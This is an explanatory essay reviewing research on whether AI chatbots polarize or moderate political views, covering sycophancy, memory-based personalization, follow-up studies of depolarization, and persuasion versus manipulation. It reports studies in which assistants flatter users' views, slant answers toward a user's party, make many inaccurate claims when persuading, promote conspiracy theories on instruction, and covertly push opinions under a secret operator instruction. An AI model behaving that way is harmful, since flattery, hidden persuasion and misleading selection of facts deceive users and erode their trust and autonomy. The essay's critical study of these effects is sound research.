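Opinions overall also became slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations, whereas they had become less spread out in the polls. This is weak evidence that chatbots drive people apart, because the increase was not clearly larger than in the control group (*p* = 0.07). The comparison of party gaps also calls for some caution, because the researchers had not planned it in advance.

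Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the parties may have stayed apart because of sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear. They did not test this, and the reason could also be that the conversation lasted ten minutes rather than a weekend, or that nobody in it disagreed with the user. An experiment could test the sycophancy explanation by randomly varying only how agreeable the model is.

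### Telling users what they want to hear

The way companies train their assistants is a good reason to suspect sycophancy. People rate a model's answers, and the training favors the kinds of answers they rated highly. Since people tend to like answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

If Marta asks whether the carbon tax is a good idea, a sycophantic assistant tells her that it is. If she asks why the tax's opponents deny climate science, the assistant accepts that they do and explains why. The second answer harms her understanding of the opponents more, and the assistant can give it without expressing any opinion about the tax.

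Some evidence from everyday use comes from *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed millions of comments posted before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in the largest political forum on the discussion site Reddit. The study placed each comment on a scale from liberal to conservative by comparing its words and phrases with those that members of Congress from each side used in speeches.

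After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments became more conservative. The average change was enough to move a typical user on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. But the comments also became less toxic and less hostile. After several checks, the researchers concluded that the 2022 midterm elections and broader trends on the site were unlikely to explain the shift.

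The researchers attribute the forum's growing divide to comments that a chatbot had probably helped write, which were more likely than others to echo the post they replied to. This reinforced shared views between users on the same side and softened disagreement between users on opposite sides. The reinforcement was much stronger, so the forum became more divided overall.

However, Wang and colleagues couldn't see who had used a chatbot, so they inferred it from signs such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. Even where they were right, a comment may echo a post because its writer asked the chatbot for a supportive reply. The measure of ideology could also mislead. Chatbots write more formally than most people on Reddit, so a comment written with one might contain more of the phrases politicians use, and look more partisan, without expressing a more extreme opinion.

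The evidence that chatbots were involved is still stronger than a before-and-after comparison, because the increase in polarization was concentrated among less active users, who showed the clearest signs of using a chatbot. The decline in hostility was more widespread and also appeared in comments that people had probably written themselves. Perhaps users became more polite because the comments around them were more polite.

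If the driver used a chatbot to reply to a post by Marta, he might seem to agree with her more than he does. Someone on her side who did the same might sound more enthusiastic about the tax than they are. She could then misjudge what both of them think.

### The same question from different accounts

An assistant may also have information about the views of the user it is agreeing with. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, even when the user hasn't asked it to remember anything. If Marta has spent months asking it about heat pumps and climate marches, those conversations give it a good indication of her views before she mentions the tax.

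Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested whether personalization changes ChatGPT's political answers. In the four days before the 2026 midterm elections, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions through each person's own account, such as "How have the tariffs affected the country?", and asked who someone who cares about the cost of living should vote for. It sent every question four times, twice with personalization on and twice with it off. The repetition matters because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, even with the same settings.

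CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that personalization moved ChatGPT's answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Two AI models from different companies rated the slant of each answer from −3 (most favorable to Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to Republicans), without being told which answers were personalized. ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasized, since the sources and tone did not differ much.

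These results are preliminary, and the effect is very small. On a seven-point scale, personalized answers differed from unpersonalized ones by only about 0.1 points more than unpersonalized answers differed from each other. Few users would notice that, and the audit didn't measure whether it changed anyone's opinion. The average could still hide larger shifts for some users, such as those who talk about politics often. CITP also notes that ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off, so the comparison may miss part of the effect.

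The audit reveals a weakness in tests, such as Anthropic's, that send a model isolated prompts. A model can answer a thousand anonymous questions fairly and still slant its answers toward each user's views when it has information about that user. Removing all such information from political answers might prevent this, but some of it is useful. An assistant that remembers Marta's false belief about the tax's opponents could correct it the next time the subject came up.

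### When users suspect a slant

An assistant has less influence on people who think it is biased against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, the GPT-4.1 experiment mentioned earlier, in which some people first read a warning about bias. They chose Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control works well or that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed the model to persuade these participants of the economists' view while remaining truthful.

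Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data came disproportionately from sources that favored the other party. Those who got the strongest version of this warning also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. A control group saw no warning.

Belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale in the control group and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who saw the strongest warning. In the control group, 34% of people abandoned the misconception completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. Some of the 1.20-point drop may be chance, since the researchers chose people who held the misconception, but the difference between the groups still measures the warning's effect.

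The warned participants stayed engaged, writing and arguing more than the control group. More arguing could help their understanding, but they also became less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. If a warning keeps people from asking, the AI cannot correct them.

In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. If that is true of users in general, the same accurate answer may do less to correct a Republican's picture of Democrats than a Democrat's picture of Republicans. A company can't fix this just by making its model more balanced, because users also have to believe it is balanced. But it would be worse if users believed a slanted model was neutral, because they would then trust its slanted answers.

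### Moderating opinion or confirming it?

Some commentators expect chatbots to make the public more moderate. Alex Kotran, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (2026) that people get better sources and less material from the political fringe when they turn to a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed. In Kotran's account, social media, where many people now get their information, rewards whatever holds their attention, while chatbots answer the question a person asks. Chatbot makers also compete for business customers such as lawyers and bankers, who need accurate answers.

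The opposing claim is that chatbots confirm what people already think, because training rewards agreement and memory gives the model a record of the user's views. The two claims partly concern different comparisons. An assistant could be more moderate than a social media feed but more agreeable than a group of strangers in Dallas, and its effect on Marta's views might then depend mainly on which one it replaced.

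No experiment described here tests Kotran's comparison. The control group in the study by Hewitt and colleagues talked about travel rather than scrolling through a feed. The argument also assumes that people use chatbots instead of social media. On Reddit, some people seem to have used chatbots to post more, and the forum became more divided.

The argument about accuracy has better support than the one about moderation. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told a model to correct economic misconceptions, people in both parties moved toward the economists' view, which is different from moving toward the political center. The effect may not occur by default, because their model had instructions to persuade, while ordinary assistants have instructions not to.

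The evidence that assistants confirm users' views is more direct, but the effects are either small or hard to attribute. The Princeton audit found a tilt toward the user's party that was very small on the audit's scale. The Reddit study found a large shift, but the researchers had to guess which comments involved a chatbot. In the conversations that Hewitt and colleagues studied, the parties did not move closer together or measurably farther apart. On this evidence, an ordinary ten-minute conversation with an assistant probably does little to polarize users or bring them closer to their opponents.

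It may matter more that different assistants influence people in similar ways. Kotran notes that OpenAI reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users. If the leading models shared a mistaken idea of why people oppose carbon taxes, they could spread it to both Marta's allies and her opponents. A study that measured only the gap between the parties would miss this, because both sides' views would have shifted in the same way.

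## How long do the effects last?

Suppose Marta's conversation with the assistant leaves her better informed about the carbon tax's opponents and a little warmer toward them. What she thinks of an opponent she meets at a town meeting a month later matters more than what she told a survey right after the conversation, but most experiments end with that survey. Some researchers followed up with their participants after a week, a month or longer, and found that warmth usually fades quickly. They learned much less about accuracy because few of them measured it again.

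### A week, a month, half a year

The table covers deep canvassing about immigrants by Kalla and Broockman, synthetic contact by Lira Luttges and colleagues, the chatbots that Kim and colleagues varied by party and agreement, the chatbot that Walter instructed to urge people toward the middle, and the arguing exercise by Zhu and colleagues. Results in points use a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of participants who answered the later survey.

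| Treatment | Outcome | Delay | Early effect | Later effect | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep canvassing | Support for policies that favor immigrants | 3 to 6 months | *d* = 0.11 | *d* = 0.08 | 58% |
| Deep canvassing | Less prejudice | 3 to 6 months | *d* = 0.07 | *d* = 0.05 (not significant) | 58% |
| Synthetic contact, largest study | Warmth toward Republicans | 1 week | *d* = 0.46 | *d* = 0.05 (not significant) | 84% |
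| Synthetic contact, two studies pooled | Warmth toward Republicans | 1 week | *d* = 0.46 and 0.58 | *d* = 0.12 | 82% |
| Chatbot opponent who agrees | Warmth toward other party | 4 weeks or more | +4.3 points | not significant | 82% |
| Chatbot opponent who agrees | Perceived distance from other party on the issue | 4 weeks or more | −11.3 points | not significant | 82% |
| Chatbot ally who disagrees | Perceived distance from own party on the issue | 4 weeks or more | +5.4 points | +3.9 points | 82% |
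| Chatbot urging the middle | Own position closer to the middle | 29 days on average | *d* = 0.42 | still significant | 70% |
| Defending one's own side against a chatbot | Smaller gap between views of allies and opponents | 2 weeks | about 0.3 standard deviations | gone | 66% |

Deep canvassing's effects look the most durable, but differences in when the studies took their first measurements exaggerate its advantage. Kalla and Broockman sent their first follow-up survey four days after the conversation, so their figures exclude any effect that vanished within three days. The chatbot researchers measured warmth immediately after the conversation, when it was probably at its peak.

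Even so, a change that lasts four and a half months on average is unusual, and these voters had plenty of reasons to change back. The conversations took place before the 2018 midterm elections, while Donald Trump was repeatedly warning voters about a caravan of migrants approaching the border.

Synthetic contact increased warmth by almost 10 degrees immediately, but the gain had shrunk to 1 degree a week later. Averages summarize these ratings poorly because many participants rated Republicans at or near zero. Lira Luttges and colleagues therefore also ranked participants from coldest to warmest and compared the ranks. By that method, about a fifth of the effect survived. In the pooled data, the surviving warmth was concentrated in the more extreme half of partisans (*d* = 0.26). This pattern may not hold up, because the larger study's planned test found no significant difference between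 more and less extreme partisans. If it does, it would be good news, since more extreme partisans are the people contact programs most want to reach.

The effects of conversations between people also vary in how long they last. In Santoro and Broockman's study, the warmth produced by 12-minute conversations about a perfect day disappeared within three months, but the Brazilians who talked about politics for at least half an hour were still less hostile three months later. The length of the conversations may explain some of the difference, and a five-minute chatbot conversation is shorter than both.

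America in One Room, which lasted a weekend, has the longest follow-up. Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the participants and the control group again about a year later. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) reports that the two groups still differed in how they intended to vote and how they voted, which the researchers attribute to participants becoming more engaged in politics. That is an impressive result for one weekend, but votes don't show whether Democrats who warmed to Republicans in Dallas still felt that way, or could still explain what Republicans wanted.

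### Comparing dozens of treatments

Any single study may have tested a weak treatment. The Strengthening Democracy Challenge reduced that risk by holding a contest, which collected 252 ideas from 419 researchers and practitioners. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) tested the 25 most promising on 32,059 Americans. Each treatment was short enough to fit into an online survey.

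Partisan animosity fell in 23 of the 25 groups, by 5 points on average across all the treatments. The most effective treatment, at 10.5 points, was a video in which pairs of British people with opposing politics got along anyway. Treatments closer to what an assistant might do for Marta had smaller effects:

- A chatbot asked people to guess where the two parties stood on various issues and then told them how far apart the parties really were. Animosity fell by 3.3 points.
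- People read that their opponents' views came from painful experiences, such as the murder of a friend by someone who had bought a gun without a proper background check. Animosity fell by 2.1 points.

Watching likable people evidently increases warmth more than learning what opponents think or why. A company that chose designs by their effect on warmth would pick the video, even if it taught users nothing about anyone's views.

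Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 people about two weeks after they had received one of ten treatments, including the seven strongest, or been in a control group. Six of the ten treatments still reduced animosity significantly, but on average only 32% of the original effect remained.

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies and reached a gloomier conclusion. The treatments reduced animosity by 5.4 points on average, almost the same as in the contest, but the effect decayed within two weeks. The contest's better result at two weeks may be due to the choice of treatments, since a strong effect can lose two-thirds of its size and still be detectable.

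### Chatbots that changed beliefs

The effects last longer when a chatbot argues about a claim than when it tries to improve feelings toward a group. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A chatbot then argued against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was no smaller two months later.

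People can also stay less confident in their political opinions for a while after talking with an AI. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 talked with 1,968 people about issues such as housing and immigration. The researchers instructed it to strengthen some people's views, weaken others', and discuss something nonpolitical with the rest. People whose views it was told to weaken became less confident in them for up to 21 days. The attempts to strengthen views did not make people more confident.

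That failure is relevant to Walter's result because the control group's bot had encouraged people in their opinions. If such encouragement has so little effect, most of the lasting difference between the groups probably came from the bot that argued for a middle position. This inference is tentative, because one experiment measured confidence and the other measured positions.

None of these changes is a gain in understanding. Marta could become less confident in the carbon tax for three weeks while still believing that its opponents deny climate change.

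### Why does warmth fade?

One explanation is that people's feelings toward the other party settle at a usual level over years and return to it after any brief change. Increased warmth would then fade, while people would retain the facts they learned. The conspiracy study is consistent with this explanation, as is the Danish deliberative poll, whose participants still knew more about the euro three months later.

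But beliefs about opponents clearly don't last just because they are beliefs. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the impression that the other party stood closer on the issue faded along with the warmth. Participants may have discounted that impression because they doubted that the bot was typical of its party.

Another explanation is that what people see in daily life restores their old beliefs about their opponents. Marta learns on Monday that most of the tax's opponents accept climate science, and by Friday she has seen six posts from people who don't. Voelkel and colleagues point out that, outside an experiment, people encounter a lot of information that may contradict what a treatment taught them.

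Only one effect lasted in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. A month after talking with a disagreeing ally, people still saw their own party as further from them on the issue, and almost three-quarters of the original effect remained. It may have lasted because partisans constantly hear what the other side supposedly wants but probably hear less about disagreements among their allies, so less of what they hear would contradict what the bot told them. This is a guess, since the researchers didn't track what anyone read afterward.

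Evidence from social media suggests that political posts alone can't explain the whole decline. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment in which a browser extension showed people on X more or fewer posts expressing partisan hostility. Over ten days, this changed their feelings toward the other party by about two points, while participants in the synthetic contact study lost almost nine points in a week. The extension changed only part of one feed, and news, television and friends may account for some of the remaining decline. But the canvassers' results survived the 2018 campaign, which suggests that hostile messages don't quickly erase every gain.

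Researchers could test this directly by asking a random half of participants to avoid political news for a week after the conversation, then checking whether they stay warmer than the other half. None of these follow-ups included such a test.

### Were people only being polite?

Some of the warmth measured right after a conversation may not reflect a real change in feeling. Someone who has just had a pleasant conversation with a Republican chatbot and then has to rate Republicans can guess what the researchers hope to see, and may rate them more warmly as a result. A week later, the researchers' hopes are less obvious, so the rating can fall even if the person's feelings haven't changed.

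Researchers have tried to keep participants from answering to please them by disguising the later survey. Walter sent it from a different researcher account, with a new layout and unrelated questions mixed in, so that participants would not connect it with the chatbot. Kim and colleagues also presented theirs as a separate study. The shift in opinion on Ukraine still appeared in Walter's disguised survey, but nearly all the effects in Kim and colleagues' experiment had disappeared. A wish to please therefore can't explain Walter's later result, but it may explain some of the early warmth that Kim and colleagues measured.

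Participants' wish to please the researchers probably had a limited effect on their answers. Walter cites research on economic experiments in which this wish shifted answers by about 0.13 standard deviations on average, less than a third of the chatbot's effect on opinion. Walter adds that participants had no obvious "right" answer, because someone who keeps an opinion under pressure looks as respectable as someone who changes it. This argument is weaker for warmth, since few people think that researchers want them to dislike their opponents. But even if the wish to please shifted answers by twice the average amount, it would explain only a little over half of synthetic contact's early effect of 0.46.

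Two other results suggest that people don't simply give the answer researchers want:

- **Canvassing without stories.** Voters who heard only arguments had just as much reason to please a friendly visitor, yet their answers hardly changed. None of the participants' comments suggested that they had connected the surveys with the visit, either.
- **Sharing money.** Voelkel and colleagues gave participants 50 cents to divide with a supporter of the other party. People in the control group gave away 17.6 cents on average, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents. The treatments that raised warmth most also tended to raise giving most. The sums are tiny, but generosity cost participants something, unlike a kind answer on a thermometer.

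So politeness probably inflates the early figures but doesn't account for most of them. The rest of the fading seems to come partly from old feelings returning and partly from new information, but we can't tell from the existing studies how much comes from each.

### Does repeating the treatment help?

If the effects of one conversation fade, a second might restore them. Assistants seem well suited to repeated conversations, since many people already use one every week. Lira Luttges and colleagues consider repetition the great strength of synthetic contact, although they haven't tested it. Voelkel and colleagues also recommend repeated or stronger treatments, delivered through schools, journalism or social media feeds.

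Holliday and colleagues ran two large experiments, one giving people several treatments in a single sitting and the other repeating treatments over time as "booster shots". Neither produced substantially larger or longer-lasting reductions in animosity.

The exercise by Zhu and colleagues is the closest thing to a repeated chatbot treatment. Participants returned two weeks later and did the same task on a new topic. Among people who had defended their own side in the first session, feelings toward opponents had improved, but the improvement was gone by the start of the second. They were asked about opponents on the new topic, however, so they might have stayed warmer toward opponents on the old one. A reduction in political intolerance had also disappeared.

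Participants also reported how readily they usually try to see things from other people's point of view. These self-reports reflect felt understanding at best. People who defended their own side scored slightly higher after the first session, but the second session did not raise their scores further. The scores of people who argued the other side rose in the two weeks between sessions, but not during either session.

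Zhu and colleagues compare this to a "sleeper effect", in which an argument gains influence after people forget their reason for resisting it. Someone who has invented a case against her own view may keep thinking about it after she has forgotten the chatbot's fluent defense of that view. The evidence for this explanation is weak. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis, the increase was small, and only ten people from the essay groups were available for comparison. Neither chatbot group ended the study significantly above where it started. A third of participants had also dropped out by the second session, and women and Republicans were more likely to leave.

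One study, however, found a lasting effect. *Durably reducing partisan animosity through multiple scalable treatments*, by Matt Hall, Brittany Solomon and their coauthors, reports a durable reduction in animosity, as its title states. The treatments combined scenes of friendly contact between the parties, accurate information about each side's views, and evidence of what the parties have in common. According to the Rooney Center's *New Article Published by Matt Hall and Brittany Solomon*, the aim was to find out whether brief treatments could have lasting effects. The researchers also looked at feelings toward specific people the participants knew, which most studies don't measure. Someone who warms to a Republican neighbor will keep meeting him, and each friendly meeting may renew the feeling.

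Holliday and colleagues argue from their results that lasting change will require attention to politicians' behavior and to the incentives that reward conflict. In Olson (2025), *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, an article from Dartmouth College, they describe interventions built on genuine dialogue as the most effective tool, though one that is difficult to scale and needs long-term investment. It is doubtful that a conversation with a chatbot counts as genuine dialogue, and the rapid fading of its effects gives some reason to think it doesn't.

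All these tests of repetition measured hostility. Repeating a fact may work differently, because people forget facts and can learn them again. If Marta's guess about the tax's opponents slips back toward 70%, an assistant can give her the survey result the next time she asks, and she will be as well informed as she was the first time. But it can't correct her guess at the town meeting if she sees no reason to ask.

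### Do corrected beliefs outlast warmth?

The follow-up studies don't show whether any gains in understanding last, which is the most important question here for an assistant meant to produce them. Lira Luttges and colleagues checked people's estimates of the other party against real answers, but only immediately after the conversation. In two other studies, they followed up a week later but measured warmth instead. Kim and colleagues asked again about the other party's position, but had no survey data to show whether the original change was a correction. Walter's later survey measured participants' own opinions on Ukraine.

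One of the contest's treatments asked people how many of their opponents supported undemocratic actions, then told them the true level, which was quite low. Right afterward, they were 5.8 points less supportive of such actions by their own side. Across the treatments that initially reduced this support, only 7% of the effect remained after two weeks, compared with 32% for animosity. This suggests that a change in attitude based on a corrected belief can fade even faster than a gain in warmth. But these figures measure attitudes, so they can't rule out that people remembered the correction and stopped acting on it.

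We therefore don't yet know whether accurate beliefs about opponents last longer than warm feelings toward them. The conspiracy study makes it plausible, but its chatbot addressed each person's reasons for a belief, while most corrections of misperceptions only supply a number. Marta may forget that 30% of the tax's opponents deny climate change. She may find it easier to remember that a man who drives 60 miles to work would pay the tax every day, because that explains why someone might oppose it. If so, an assistant that gave her both the number and the reason might have a more lasting effect than one that gave only the number.

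Measuring how long the effects last would require asking the same questions again later. Suppose Marta's guess, which fell from 70% to 40% during the conversation, is 45% a month later, while her warmth is back at its old level. Her improved understanding would then have lasted longer than her increased warmth. But such guesses vary between surveys anyway, so a real test would need a few hundred people and a control group.

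## When does an assistant's help become manipulation?

An assistant that explains why people oppose the carbon tax may also change Marta's mind about it. That isn't necessarily a fault, because she may have heard a good argument for the first time. But a company could use the same conversation to push her toward an opinion it prefers, and she might not notice. Philosophers have tried to define what separates persuasion from manipulation, and researchers have measured how far chatbots instructed to persuade can shift people's opinions.

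### Drawing the line

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". Manipulation exploits their biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to make their decisions worse or less their own. This definition depends on an answer's likely effect, so applying it doesn't require proof of intent. The researchers admit that the two kinds are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and also shame a client about their body.

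Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason (often by staying hidden), as trickery, or as pressure. Each is hard to apply to some obvious cases of manipulation. A teenager who nags a parent for a phone hides nothing and tricks nobody, and a con artist may put no pressure on anyone.

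In his encyclopedia entry *Manipulation*, Robert Noggle (2025) looks for what all these cases share and defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. The mistake can be in attention as well as belief. In earlier work that the entry describes, Noggle argued that a person's attention goes wrong when it settles on something less relevant to the choice at hand. An assistant could therefore manipulate Marta using only true statements, by dwelling on whatever is most likely to move her.

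Every answer has to put something first and leave something out, but choosing the order deliberately can still be worse than choosing it by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man on a crowded subway car, who can't avoid bumping into people but isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, an assistant has to mention some objection to the tax first, but that doesn't entitle its maker to pick the order that shifts Marta's opinion the most.

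### Three ways to bring up the other side

Suppose Marta asks why people oppose the tax, and the assistant gives the reasons opponents most often give in surveys. If this weakens her support, she has changed her mind because of relevant facts she asked for. It would be different if the assistant chose the reasons most likely to sway her and presented them as the most common ones. Even if every reason were sound, she would be mistaken about why people oppose the tax, which is what she asked.

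Now suppose Marta only asks for help with a letter to a newspaper in favor of the tax. The assistant writes it, then adds that many opponents accept climate science and worry about fuel costs. She didn't ask for this, but she can see it, ignore it or tell the assistant to stop, and it might improve her letter. Raising the other side unasked isn't manipulative in itself. It could become so if the assistant kept returning to the subject until she gave in. It would be unfair if the assistant added opposing views to Marta's letters but never to those of the driver who opposes the tax. Neither could discover this from their own conversations.

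Finally, suppose the operator has secretly told the assistant to move users toward the center, as Walter told a chatbot to do on aid to Ukraine. The arguments may all be accurate, as Walter's fact-checked ones were meant to be. But Marta thinks the assistant chose them to inform her, when it chose them to change her position. She would probably weigh them differently if she knew. Her mistake about their purpose helps the arguments persuade her, so this is manipulation on Noggle's account, and clearly so on theories that define manipulation as hidden influence. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is harder to apply, because the assistant offers relevant facts and sound reasons and misrepresents only why it is offering them.

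One way to tell these cases apart is whether the assistant's influence depends on Marta not seeing its instructions. The assistant would be just as useful to her if she read the instruction "explain what opponents believe, using survey data". But if she read "move the user toward the center without saying so", she would have good reason to be suspicious of everything the assistant said afterward.

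### Better than champion debaters

The distinction between help and manipulation matters more because chatbots can change people's views. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes with either one of several AI models or a person trying to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

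The 56 human persuaders were debaters, including four world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead over them |
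|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans. The AI was also about three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

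The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and started in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more.

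These were text conversations between strangers, a setting that favors AI. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or good listening did no better than those who relied on facts, but stories may work better in person than in text. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

### The cost of quantity

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive. In these, 76,977 people in Britain talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to imitate deep canvassing did worse than those told only to be persuasive. Adapting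 the arguments to the individual user added less than half a point.

In these experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, whereas Walter and Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage. The much larger sample makes the new result more reliable. But the message was only 200 words long, and people who talked for nine minutes probably read many more claims, so the number of claims may again explain the difference.

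More claims also meant more false ones. Fact-checking by another model, which the researchers compared with the work of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. Accuracy was lower in the set-ups that persuaded best:

| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
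| Inaccurate claims per conversation (the two figures multiplied) | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Errors may become more common as a model produces more material. A developer could therefore remove the errors without losing whatever good the conversation does.

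We can't expect users to catch the errors themselves. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" barely correlated with how many of the partner's claims were false (r = 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Suppose a chatbot makes 22 claims about the carbon tax's opponents and Marta comes away feeling well informed. Six or seven of the claims may be wrong, and she can't tell which from how well informed she feels.

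### Misleading people with the truth

A chatbot can also spread falsehoods on purpose. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. With OpenAI's standard GPT-4o, which was allowed to lie, belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points on a 0-to-100 scale when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.9 when the chatbot argued against it. The chatbot was not clearly more persuasive when it argued for the truth, although arguing against a theory produced more very large changes of mind.

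In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still reduced belief by about 11 points but raised it by only 4.6. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

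The remaining 4.6 points suggest that accuracy is not enough, because the model still persuaded some people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. It could distort Marta's picture of her opponents in the same way. It might tell her that an oil company paid for advertisements against the tax and that three senators who oppose it deny climate change. Even if both statements were true, they would give her the wrong idea of most opponents.

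In these experiments, after people had heard the case for a conspiracy theory, a second conversation corrected the false claims, and they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But someone first has to find out that a correction is needed, and a misleading case made only of selected true facts has no false claims to correct.

### Slants that users notice and follow anyway

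We might expect people to protect themselves once they notice that a chatbot is biased. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They didn't tell participants about the slant. In one task, participants divided a city budget, asked the chatbot for feedback, and then divided it again.

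Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the chatbot's side, even when it was the opposite of their own. Democrats who talked with the conservative version raised the share for veterans by an average of 5.5 percentage points and cut education by 5.7. Republicans who talked with the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The versions used similar persuasive techniques but drew attention to different things, such as safety in one case and fairness in another. Noggle's point about attention covers this kind of influence.

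About 54% of those who talked with a biased version recognized the bias, and their opinions seemed to shift as much as those of people who didn't. The finding is tentative because the groups were small and the researchers couldn't randomly assign who noticed. It also seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, in which a warning about bias made a chatbot less persuasive. But their participants read the warning before the conversation, so they could doubt each argument as it came. Someone who notices the bias halfway through may already have accepted the chatbot's description of the problem.

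### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot meant to change their minds. Ordinary users mostly ask chatbots about other things. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built their own assistant, with web search, voice and other usual features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

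After participants had used the assistant for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- **Hidden persuasion (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, a secret instruction told the assistant to argue against the user's own position on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally, as in a conversation about jobs or automation.
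- **Control (1,106 people).** The assistant had no such instruction.
- **One open conversation (632 people).** These people used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks. In the final survey, a chatbot then openly argued against their position on basic income.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions on it and because it fits into many everyday conversations. They still had trouble getting the assistant to raise it. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden persuasion group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page. By the end, 40% of the group had never encountered it.

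Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and hidden persuasion by about 1, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

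The 0.034 figure is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people whom the argument never reached. For the 60% it did reach, a rough estimate is 0.034 / 0.60, or 0.057. This assumes that the secret instruction had no effect on people who never met the topic, which is plausible because it gave the assistant nothing to do in their conversations. Velez and colleagues estimate 0.068 for people with whom the assistant argued its assigned side. They divide by 0.51 because the instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points. Both estimates are less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, so the rarity of the topic can't be the whole explanation.

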